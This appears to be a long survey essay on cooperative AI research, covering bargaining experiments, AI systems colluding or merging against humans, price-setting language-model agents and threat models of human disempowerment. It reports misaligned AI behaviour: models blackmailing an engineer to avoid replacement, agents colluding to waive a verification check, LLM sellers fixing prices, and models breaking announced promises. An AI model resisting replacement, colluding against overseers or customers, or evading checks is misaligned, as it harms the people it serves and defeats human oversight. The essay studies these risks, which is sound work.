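Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games. Two, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated version of the unequal concert game and a new coin game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid. The agents can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always doing so gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. Under a welfare function that gives weight to equality, the other agent could sometimes take a coin of its own colour without being punished.

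Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. One, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's actions affect what its opponent learns, and has no explicit welfare function. The other, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy to maximize a chosen welfare function and switches to punishment when it detects defection. As the welfare function, they used either the sum of payoffs or a function that also penalised inequality.

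They then tested agents with their training partners and with partners trained separately. An outcome earned a full score if it was the best possible under any of the welfare functions in use, so agents weren't penalized for favoring one idea of fairness over another. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they had the same welfare function and much worse when they had different ones.

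Agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, tit-for-tat agents didn't treat a partner's use of a different welfare function as defection, but they had no way to respond to it. In the new coin game, they mistook some of their partner's attempts to be fair for defection and punished them. LOLA agents also settled on different outcomes in different training runs of the concert game, then failed to coordinate when agents from different runs played each other. Agents can therefore acquire incompatible standards that no one chose.

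Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only what it still regards as defection. Cooperation improved significantly even when only one agent was flexible in this way. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' sets did not overlap.

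But flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either the sum or the inequality-averse function will end up with the inequality-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. In the example with outcomes (10, 2) and (6, 5), suppose two flexible players reach each outcome half the time.

| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 insists on (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 8, 3.5 | 6, 5 |
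| **Player 1 insists on (10, 2)** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists. This is Chicken again, so each player wants to be the first to commit to its own idea of fairness. Flexibility makes agreement more likely but doesn't remove the conflict over who has to be flexible.

The experiments are useful evidence that two systems trained to cooperate can fail to cooperate with each other, but they are very simple. The agents played small two-player games and knew each other's rewards, and the researchers chose the possible welfare functions in advance. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may disagree about facts as well as fairness, and may have reasons to hide their preferences.

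### Lowering the cost of disagreement

Safe Pareto improvements address the same difficulty by making disagreement less harmful. They leave each player's bargaining position unchanged and don't require the players to agree on a fair outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives this as one of their main advantages over rules such as the Nash product, and counts simulated conflict as one such improvement.

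In the example above, the players could arrange to receive 6 and 2 whenever they both insist. Each then gets what it would have received by giving in, and neither has to accept the other's view of fairness. Without this arrangement, if both choose at random with odds that neither would gain by changing, they clash about 11 per cent of the time and expect payoffs of 7.5 and 2.9. The arrangement raises those payoffs to 8.1 and 3.1 if they keep making the same demands.

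But the fallback also removes the penalty for insisting. When the other player insists, Player 1 now gets 6 whether or not it gives in, and Player 2 similarly gets 2. If both then always insist, they get 6 and 2, and each is worse off than before the fallback existed. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured against them. One remedy he discusses is "participation independence", which requires an agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side had refused the arrangement.

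DiGiovanni adds that an agent might fear that opponents who refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement will bargain harder against it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives conditions under which agents would each prefer to take part, but these include assumptions about what agents believe and how well they can verify one another's commitments. DiGiovanni thinks AI systems will probably use such improvements without outside help, but he worries about cases where an early decision makes this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect what it valued from further threats.

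### When work on conflict makes a difference

Shah had doubted that work on conflict should take priority over making AI systems do what people want. In September 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni took up a similar question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, powerful abilities, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They argued that work aimed specifically at conflict is useful only if AGI systems sometimes fail to avoid conflict by themselves. "Intent alignment", getting AI systems to try to do what their overseers want, must also be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing that conflict.

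In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton and colleagues call a conflict costly if there is another outcome that everyone involved would prefer. They argue that even capable systems may get into such conflicts because they cannot make credible commitments or disclose private information. Early systems may also be under pressure not to adopt technology that would help them cooperate. And better commitments and disclosure alone can't solve miscoordination of the kind in the concert game.

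Some agents may not want to avoid conflict. In the territory example, fighting gives the countries an expected 5 and 1, and the simulator gives them 7 and 3. Suppose each country cares as much about reducing its rival's payoff as about raising its own. It then considers only the difference between the payoffs, which is 4 either way, so it gains nothing from using the simulator. A country that cares even more about hurting its rival would prefer war. Better bargaining can't help here, because there is no outcome that both sides prefer.

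Preventing conflict requires changing agents' preferences, which teaching them to cooperate does not. Clifton and colleagues describe cooperative AI as helping agents cooperate without changing their preferences, and say it does not aim to make agents "prosocial". Their own programme includes changing preferences, for example by avoiding training that rewards spite. If developers select AI systems for beating one another, a system can gain by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own. Clifton and colleagues think developers might be able to prevent spiteful preferences from forming even if they fail to align a system in other ways.

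Even a well-meaning system might make a disastrous commitment before its overseers could stop it, or misunderstand how they would want it to bargain. A game in Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper independently supports the view that good intentions may not be enough. Two agents provide a service whose quality is the lower of two numbers they choose, from 0 to 7. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it alone chose the lower number, or 2 if they chose the same number. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to go lower exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Both agents care about quality, which is all the humans want, but a small competing motive leads them to provide the lowest quality possible.

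Clifton and colleagues tentatively concluded that work on conflict could make a difference. They recommended research on how to prevent well-aligned systems from locking in bad bargaining decisions, and on where conflict-seeking preferences come from. They acknowledged that the real disagreement is over how likely and how large different conflicts would be, but they estimated neither. Like Shah, they thought the case was stronger for people who prioritize s-risks. Collusion between AI systems against humans was outside the scope of their posts.

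The Center's research has since followed both recommendations. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, the Center spent most of its research effort that year on AI conflict. It was also studying evidential cooperation in large worlds, a form of cooperation based on the idea that acting well according to distant agents' values makes it more likely that those agents act well according to one's own. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center turned most of its research effort to experiments with language models.

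The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page now lists two main agendas. One is on safe Pareto improvements, and the Center says the 2020 agenda "remains influential" there in particular. The other is on "model personas", the bundles of character traits that language models pick up in training, and the Center says it studies traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. In 2019, the preface had placed hatred, sadism and other malevolent motives outside the conflict agenda's scope.

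Some evidence suggests that such traits can appear without anyone intending them. In a study the Center lists among its outputs, researchers including the Center's Niels Warncke trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, and some gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The result doesn't show that these models would start or prolong a conflict, but it makes it harder to assume that an AI system will try to avoid one.

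## Early warnings that AI systems might cooperate at humans' expense

Two AI systems could do people great harm by dividing up what people own instead of fighting over it. Neither research programme focused on this danger, but a few other writers did between 2019 and 2021, mostly in blog and forum posts.

In its section on downsides, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes cooperation that harms victims of crime, consumers and rival countries. Its pricing software example comes closest to machines cooperating against people, but even there Dafoe and colleagues have in mind firms that use the software and keep the profit. None of their examples has AI systems cooperating against humanity as a whole. Their definition of the field allows for such a case, because they want the field to help "individuals, humans and machines" improve their joint welfare. They also warn against letting "Cooperative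 AI" absorb neighbouring ideas such as aligned AI. That keeps the term precise, but it separates machines' ability to cooperate from their goals, and the danger depends on both.

Clifton came closer to the problem of AI systems cooperating at humans' expense when he asked whether systems that share human goals could cooperate with systems that don't. In such a deal, one side represents people, which isn't true when both systems lack human goals.

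### Why AI systems might merge

In a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AI systems to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and staff pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, since two systems could create a third to act for both.

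Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he suggested that AI systems could combine their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that turning a region's farmland into factories is worth 10 to one system and 8 to the other, and leaving it alone is worth nothing to either. Any weighted average gives the factories a value between 8 and 10, so the merged system builds them. The people who live off the farmland could lose 100 without changing the result, because their loss isn't included in either function.

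The first of Dai's two conclusions was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humanity's future among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson hoped the robots would protect people's property under the same laws that kept the peace among themselves. Dai answered that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace, so they would have no self-interested reason to maintain the laws that protect people.

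Dai also thought that a "corrigible" AI system, one that lets people shut it down or change it, could not merge with a system that wasn't corrigible or was corrigible in a different way. If merging brings a competitive advantage, the systems that people can still control will tend to lose.

One reader pointed out that people often fail to cooperate because they can't agree how to split the gains, and that AI systems would have the same trouble. Dai thought enforcing an agreement was usually harder than reaching one, because the loser of a simulated war may start a real one. If country A would beat country B nine times in ten and can still fight after losing the simulation, B's chance of being conquered rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

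Another reader doubted that advanced AI systems would have explicit utility functions to combine. Software that can copy itself anywhere might also find it easier than people do to break a promise and get away with it. Dai replied that merging was only an example, and that designers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did. Some of those minds, Dai argued, will coordinate far better than people, and competition will favour them. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible in the long run, but it gives little reason to expect any particular system to coordinate that well.

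A third reader offered a historical parallel that doesn't depend on merging. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to be protected by the rules Europeans applied to each other would have been badly wrong. Europeans also fought over colonies, but the parallel shows that rivals can agree at someone else's expense without trusting each other much.

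In June 2019, Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* dropped the assumption that AI systems have explicit utility functions. Companies gain by growing, but the cost of coordinating staff rises faster than their number, so beyond some size further growth is unprofitable. If each worker produces 100 and each pair of workers costs 1 in misunderstandings and office politics, the 101st worker adds 100 but also creates 100 new pairs, so hiring more brings no gain. If copies of one AI system did the work and each pair cost 0.01, the company could grow to about 10,000 workers before reaching the same limit.

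The copies in this example could all be corrigible and loyal to one person, such as the chief executive. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of a single AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, to outcompete the rest. That AGI would do exactly what the leader wanted, but everyone else, except perhaps a small circle around the leader, would be an outsider. Making an AGI loyal would therefore not by itself protect most people.

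### Coalitions that nobody can break up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *Coordination, Good and Bad* in 2020, three months before the final version of "Open Problems" appeared. The essay is about human groups, but its account of harmful cooperation helps explain why merging would matter. Buterin agreed that it would be better for everyone to coordinate than for nobody to, but denied that every step towards universal coordination is an improvement. When only some people coordinate, they can do great damage to those "outside the circle of coordination", as when sellers raise prices together or a lobbyist bribes a politician. This is a reason for caution about the hypothesis that widely shared cooperative skill is beneficial, because even if the end result is good, the stages before everyone cooperates may be very harmful.

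Buterin used "collusion" to mean any undesired coordination. He included extortion, such as demanding someone's political support under threat of revealing an affair. Dafoe and colleagues distinguished coercion from cooperation, and Clifton called it a failure of cooperation, but Buterin treated it as a kind of harmful cooperation.

His main model is a majority game, in which any two of three players can seize a fixed prize and split it.

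| Round | A | B | C | Who joins forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nobody yet |
| **2** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| **3** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | A and C |
| **4** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | B and C |

In each round after the first, two players agree on a split that both prefer to the previous one. Some pair can always do this, so no arrangement is stable. Buterin thinks this helps explain why politics never settles down.

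The instability also protects whoever is left out, because that player can always offer one of the others a better deal. Now suppose A and B are AI systems, C is humanity, and the two systems merge after round 2. Humanity then has nobody to make an offer to, so its share stays at zero. Extending the game this way relies on the strong assumption that two AI systems could take everything without human help. If humanity and system A had bound themselves to each other first, B would have been left out instead. The ability to commit could therefore help people as much as AI systems, as long as at least one capable system will deal with them.

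Buterin also lists things that stop harmful coalitions in practice. The members may have scruples or quarrel over the gains, one of them may blow the whistle, and the people they have excluded may organise against them. Copies of one AI system with the same goal would have no reason to quarrel over the gains, and perhaps none of them would blow the whistle.

Buterin favours rules that make collusion harder to sustain, such as the secret ballot, because voters who can't prove how they voted can't credibly sell their votes. Clifton's agents, by contrast, read each other's code to check that a promise will hold. Making AI systems transparent to one another helps them cooperate, even when people don't want them to. Outsiders may also struggle to tell good cooperation from bad. In Buterin's example, independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10 and colluding sellers between $8 and $13, so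 a price of $8.75 is consistent with either.

### Many people and many AI systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020) was the first long technical agenda on humanity's survival among many AI systems, and it examined 29 research directions. Dafoe and colleagues mentioned it as an agenda from the AI safety community.

Critch and Krueger sorted their 29 research directions by how many people delegate work and how many AI systems they delegate it to. Twelve concern "single/single" delegation, in which one person or organisation relies on one system, and only four concern "multi/multi" delegation, in which many rely on many. Elsewhere, though, they question whether getting single/single delegation right would be enough. The last of the four multi/multi directions is on "human-compatible equilibria", so called because two AI systems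 could settle into an equilibrium that leaves people with nothing.

Critch and Krueger's list of dangerous social conditions includes the economic displacement of humans and "human enfeeblement". Critch later described economic displacement as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction, both caused by automation. This is an extreme form of exclusion, and it makes the moral question easier. Dafoe and colleagues had to leave open how to weigh cooperators' gains against outsiders' losses, but few people would accept human extinction in exchange for such gains. Critch and Krueger did not argue that extinction was likely. They chose to focus on it partly because it is a concrete outcome that almost everyone wants to avoid.

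Critch and Krueger also discussed the possible side effects of every research direction they covered, because none was safe in all circumstances. They wrote that including only directions with no possible harms would have produced "a very empty document". These discussions help a researcher choose a project more than Clifton's general warning or the three pages on downsides in "Open Problems" do, although Critch and Krueger called their method of assessing impact highly rudimentary.

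### The production web

In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of humanity dying out without any single person or machine being the cause. "Multipolar" means involving several powerful actors.

In one story, software that helps managers make profitable decisions works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that refuse to automate fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. People receive many cheap goods and can't tell whether the companies are serving them or just keeping them happy. By the time they can tell, the companies are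 too well defended and too necessary to shut down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

In the story, antitrust policy doesn't stop the production web, because the legal test is whether consumers are being harmed, and the web's goods keep getting cheaper. The full cartel described earlier would fail that test immediately because it triples the price, but the production web would pass until people had lost the power to do anything about it. A planner who measures harm to outsiders by the prices they pay this year would miss the danger.

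Critch varied the story to show that its ending hardly depends on details such as whether engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or whether banks automate or get bypassed. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that reaches its result whichever agents carry out the steps. In his everyday example, a group walking to a restaurant gets there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. In the story, competitive pressure to produce drives the process.

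A faster version replaces the companies with organisations run by software. Within about a year they build free homes for people and persuade every nuclear power to disarm. Then three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war. At that point the three have avoided a damaging fight and each is better off. They are therefore cooperating by the definition in "Open Problems", and peacefully by Clifton's, but the people living in the sectors have no part in the agreement.

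Even so, Critch didn't conclude that researchers should avoid working on cooperation. He wanted less competitive pressure and more cooperation among companies and countries, and he praised "Open Problems" for connecting people who worry about extinction with people who study multi-agent learning. In his view, people lose control because they fail to agree among themselves to slow down.

A coalition of AI systems against the rest of humanity may also include some humans. Critch's post quotes a case by Katja Grace, added at a commenter's suggestion, in which Bob uses AI to build a thriving business while the AI's values determine the future. "They chose it together," Grace writes, and everyone else was worse off.

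### Whether loyal AI systems would solve the problem

Critch's critics mostly argued that the AI systems in his stories were misaligned. One critic wrote that a company loyal to its shareholders would automate and trade just as readily, but would still hand over the proceeds when shareholders asked and warn its board about a coming disaster. On this view, it was unclear where harm would come from if each system did what its owner wanted.

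Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that small faults compound. A system that has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right at each of a million steps has essentially no chance of being right at all of them. He also described how owners might themselves give up control. In his example, a board that holds regular meetings to check on its automated chief executive finds that they slow the company down, so it holds fewer. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but none can stop alone. His critic answered that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a clear example of misalignment.

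Critch and a critic also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. The critic imagined someone who saves 95 per cent of their income in a world where the average is 99 per cent, and estimated that their share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third. On either figure, a company could spend a good deal on human welfare without quickly being driven out of business. Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values would be larger, because rivals would copy companies that did so.

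The most important exchange about machine cooperation was over why machines would cooperate better than people. Critch suggested that the parts of each country devoted to production would work well together, and drew on Dai's idea that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily. The critic asked for an example, and argued that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for it, so competition wouldn't favour giving it away. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, which is true, but human firms do this too.

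The critic was right that the stories don't show machines sticking together against people, but the machines may not have to. Ordinary trade between automated companies is enough to push people out if people no longer have anything the companies need and can no longer enforce their claims. The real disagreement was over whether loyal AI systems would let this happen, and the exchange left it unresolved.

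Another critic expected governments to step in. The critic estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output, and argued that they were powerful enough to force a slowdown and few enough to agree on one. The critic also thought honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were about to die. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated the chance of extinction this century through such a race to give up control at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. He also rejected the suggestion that cooperation was the problem, saying that people were failing to cooperate on alignment and needed to get better at both cooperating and aligning AI.

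### Three ways cooperative AI could help

In his review of the *Nature* commentary, Rohin Shah saw three ways in which work on cooperative AI could reduce existential risk. AI systems that are better at cooperating in general should be less likely to fall into conflicts, bargaining failures and commitment races. Systems that are better at cooperating with humans should be easier to align with the person they work for, and should get along better with everyone else. Systems that help others cooperate could make it easier to deal with nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases. Shah was most hopeful about this last benefit, because he saw the most room for improvement there.

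When humans are outsiders, the first benefit is weakened far more than the others. The three organisations that divide the Earth have avoided the traps Shah lists, but their skill at cooperating does not help people. Skill at cooperating with humans gives people a place in the agreement, if the systems' goals lead them to use it. Shah linked to arguments against the goal but expressed no other doubt about it.

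Shah was less sure about the method the commentary promoted, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the rewards they get in dealing with one another. He thought it might work better to train a large language model first and then fine-tune it to be cooperative using human judgments. Human judges could mark down a deal that two systems had struck at other people's expense. A reward in a multi-agent game would penalize such a deal only if the game's designers had accounted for the people outside it.

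## Whether cooperative skill can be built without coercion and collusion

Training AI agents to cooperate is safest if it doesn't also make them better at threats and price fixing. Dafoe and colleagues asked in 2020 whether some capabilities are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. They named several candidates but tested none. Other researchers have since run relevant experiments, although most were studying something else, such as pricing, lying or safety training.

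### Skills that might favour cooperation

The candidates for building cooperative skill without coercion or collusion are non-binding communication, trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that verifies what an agent has observed, norms against lying, and commitments that need everyone's consent. All of them would help honest partners, but the harder test is whether a cartel or an extorter would want them too.

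Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Dafoe and colleagues thought that skill at cheap talk plausibly favours cooperation, because a listener who does worse by paying attention can stop listening. Ignoring messages can even protect against threats, since nobody gains by threatening someone who visibly never reads them. But that person also misses every useful message, and ignoring messages protects only those who receive them. If two firms use cheap talk to agree on a high price, both gain by listening, while their customers, who aren't part of the conversation, pay more.

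Agents also need to notice when communication is harming them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five language-model agents playing six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, saw the others' announcements and then acted. How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in another, and Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the games with the most broken promises, the private plan already included the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time, though a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its choice.

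A broken promise isn't always harmful. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents went against their announcements 96.7 per cent of the time, and all ended up ordering the expensive dish, for a payoff of 2 each. Llama agents went against theirs 98.4 per cent of the time, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Their payoff was 2.99 each, almost the 3 they would get if everyone always ordered the cheap dish.

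The results for mixed groups count more strongly against cheap talk. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which left one side with lower payoffs from the first round to the last. The losing side may have been able to protect itself by ignoring the channel, but it didn't learn to do so in ten rounds. Ten rounds is a short time, but until agents learn to ignore the channel, being able to do so gives them little protection.

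Most of the other candidates would help cartels. A member gains by secretly undercutting the agreed price, so the others need to know what it really charges, and tamper-proof sales records would show them. A mediator trusted by all the firms could collect their data and recommend a price to each. Extorters could use these tools too. Verification would help the ransomware hacker to be believed, and a gang with a reputation for carrying out threats needs to carry out fewer of them. A norm against lying would do little to stop blackmailers, who usually threaten to reveal something true.

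One advantage of mediators is that a regulator can inspect them. Their designers can also instruct them to refuse deals that hurt outsiders. It is much harder to attach that condition to a general habit of honesty between two firms.

Contracts and other multilateral commitments take effect only once every party has agreed. Dafoe and colleagues thought they might favour cooperation more than unilateral commitments do. They probably do help against extortion, since no target would agree to be threatened. But an extorter can make the threat first and then offer the contract. A blackmailer, for example, can demand that the victim sign an agreement in return for compromising photographs. Courts refuse to enforce agreements made under duress, but this requires someone to judge how the agreement was reached. Requiring consent also does not prevent cartels, because all their members consent.

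### Contracts, mediators and reputation among language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these tools on six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas and were told to maximise their own points. When the tool was a mediator or a contract, each model proposed one, and the players then voted on the proposals.

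The table gives the average gain from cooperation as a share of what the players would gain if they all cooperated. The last column shows results from Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of a population in which the more successful models became more common.

| Tool | All models equally common | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with the histories of past partners too** | 23% | not measured |
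| **Reputation, with the partner's own history only** | 32% | not measured |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked well for these models, while reputation, which Dafoe and colleagues also hoped would help, did little. Neither contracts nor mediators depend on kindness, since most models justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. This makes both tools robust, but they would also work for selfish agents with a harmful joint project.

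A theorem in the same paper makes the problem precise. It applies to any one-shot game in which some set of actions gives every player more than a given Nash equilibrium does. Rational players can reach that better outcome with a mediator or a contract. They can also reach it with repeated play, or with the fuller kind of reputation, if another round is likely enough. The theorem covers only the players' payoffs, not the effects on anyone else.

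It therefore covers the two firms in the earlier example, which earn nothing at a price of 20 and could earn 800 each at 60. Prices are whole numbers, which keeps the game finite. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, the figure Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, play lasts five rounds on average. A firm that keeps its price at 60 then expects to earn 4,000 in total. A firm that cuts its price to 59 takes the whole market for one round and earns 1,599, but its rival then charges 20 permanently and neither firm earns anything more. Both firms therefore keep the price at 60. With six firms, each could expect only about 1,333 from the cartel, so a firm would earn more by undercutting the others.

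The theorem is less useful to an extorter, because it covers only outcomes that leave everyone better off than the equilibrium. Repeated play in general has no such limit, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that it can sustain a vast variety of payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others combined against them. A strong player can therefore use the threat of lasting punishment to collect tribute.

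### Software that sets prices

The 2020 warning about collusion rested partly on simulations that Emilio Calvano and his colleagues published that year. In them, sellers set prices by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from experience how much profit each price will bring in the long run. The sellers never communicated, but they learned to charge more than they would have under competition, and they answered a price cut with punishments that faded over several periods. But the algorithms needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

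Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in much the same market. In their baseline setup, each unit costs 1 to make. By the standard formulas, two competing sellers would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92, earning about 50% more and selling over 20% fewer units.

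Fish and colleagues had two competing GPT-4 agents set prices in a market, each with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They ran the market 42 times, for 300 periods each, with two versions of the instructions. Neither version suggested collusion, and the agents didn't know that their competitor was a machine. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both. One version mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The other only repeated that profit mattered, and it led to higher prices than the first and to profits close to a monopolist's. They got similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

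Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause of the high prices. Each agent wrote notes for its next turn, and some of these expressed a wish to avoid a price war. The researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence expressing this wish, and let the agent choose again. It then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars helps to cause high prices. Agents also tended to match a rival's price cuts and increases, with a response that faded over several periods. This resembles the forgiving punishment that Clifton wanted cooperative agents to learn. It would be admirable in another setting, but here it makes customers pay more.

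Other experiments show that this kind of collusion breaks down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and varied one condition at a time. A "patient" agent in the table is instructed to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
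| **Two patient agents, one a smaller model** | 21% |
| **One patient agent and one that cares only about the present** | 10% |
| **Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices** | 7% |
| **One patient agent and one Q-learner that is still learning** | 8% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

The agents still colluded when they differed in ability, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Collusion weakened when one agent was short-sighted, couldn't see what its rival was doing, or used an algorithm that couldn't interpret its rival's signals. Cooperative AI research tries to remove these obstacles. Better understanding and verification would help most partnerships, but in this market they would raise prices.

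In a further test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion also changed the agents' behaviour. Sellers have little reason to give that instruction unless a regulator requires it.

The information agents receive may matter more than their abilities. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer. They tested seven ordinary learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against a copy of itself, and 25 of the pairings had reached competitive prices after ten million periods. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period after seeing the full recent history of both sellers' prices. When two language-model agents instead saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a spread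 of prices for many periods at a time, prices fell towards the competitive level.

This result is hopeful for separating good cooperation from bad, because it suggests that a regulator could prevent some collusion without making the models less capable. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. The result also means that a regulator can't judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone.

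Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific legal meaning. The sellers' joint restraint still meets the definition Dafoe and colleagues used, because it undermines competition that benefits customers, whether or not anyone intended it.

None of these experiments establishes harm in a real market, because a formula stands in for the customers, no new seller can enter, and most of the markets contain two firms. Keppo and colleagues say that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Evidence on older pricing software is suggestive. A field study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them, as one would expect if the algorithms weakened competition. Fish and colleagues also cite a finding that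 markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but software could have the same effect by better estimating what each customer will pay.

The 2020 warning that pricing software might collude without explicit communication has held up in simulated markets with few sellers. How often such collusion happens elsewhere is still unknown.

### Collusion outside markets

Agents that check one another's work can also collude. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents had to apply a verification rule that was impossible to satisfy, and they began waiving it. The researchers then saved the run and changed one condition at a time. Removing the incentive didn't stop the collusion. Replacing one of the two agents ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent kept behaving as before. Wiping the agents' memory stopped the collusion in all three models tested, but when only part of the memory was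 removed, it continued in 8 of 9 cases. Repairing the fault that made the rule impossible to satisfy stopped the collusion immediately.

A rule that is impossible to follow is a mild test of collusion, since waiving it may be sensible. It is more troubling that the collusion persisted, because a supervisor who removes the reward for colluding, or one of the colluders, may expect the collusion to stop.

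*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a larger cooperating group a secret channel. When their instructions didn't mention collusion, the pair gained an advantage in 58 per cent of the models tested, compared with 79 per cent when the prompt called for collusion. The 58 per cent is weak evidence of collusion, because about half of the models would show some advantage by luck even if the channel made no difference. On a separate measure, a judge model flagged collusion in 11 per cent of the models with ordinary instructions and 79 per cent with the collusive prompt. The models could clearly collude when told to, but the experiment gives much less reason to think that they tend to do so without being told.

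### Blackmail by language models

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) noted that algorithmic coercion had received less attention than manipulation, even though it could be a problem for cooperative AI, where punishment strategies are important. Manipulation interferes with a person's judgment, while coercion leaves it intact and relies on the person choosing the only acceptable option left. Making people or AI agents better at reasoning therefore doesn't protect them from coercion.

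Attention grew in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published a test in which a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic tested 16 models and wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that models from every developer misbehaved in some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

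These high rates measure the models' disposition, meaning what they tend to do in a given situation, rather than their skill at coercion. The researchers had supplied both the secret and the motive, so a model only had to connect them and write a message. A model that is unable to blackmail anyone would get the same result as one that could do it well and chooses not to.

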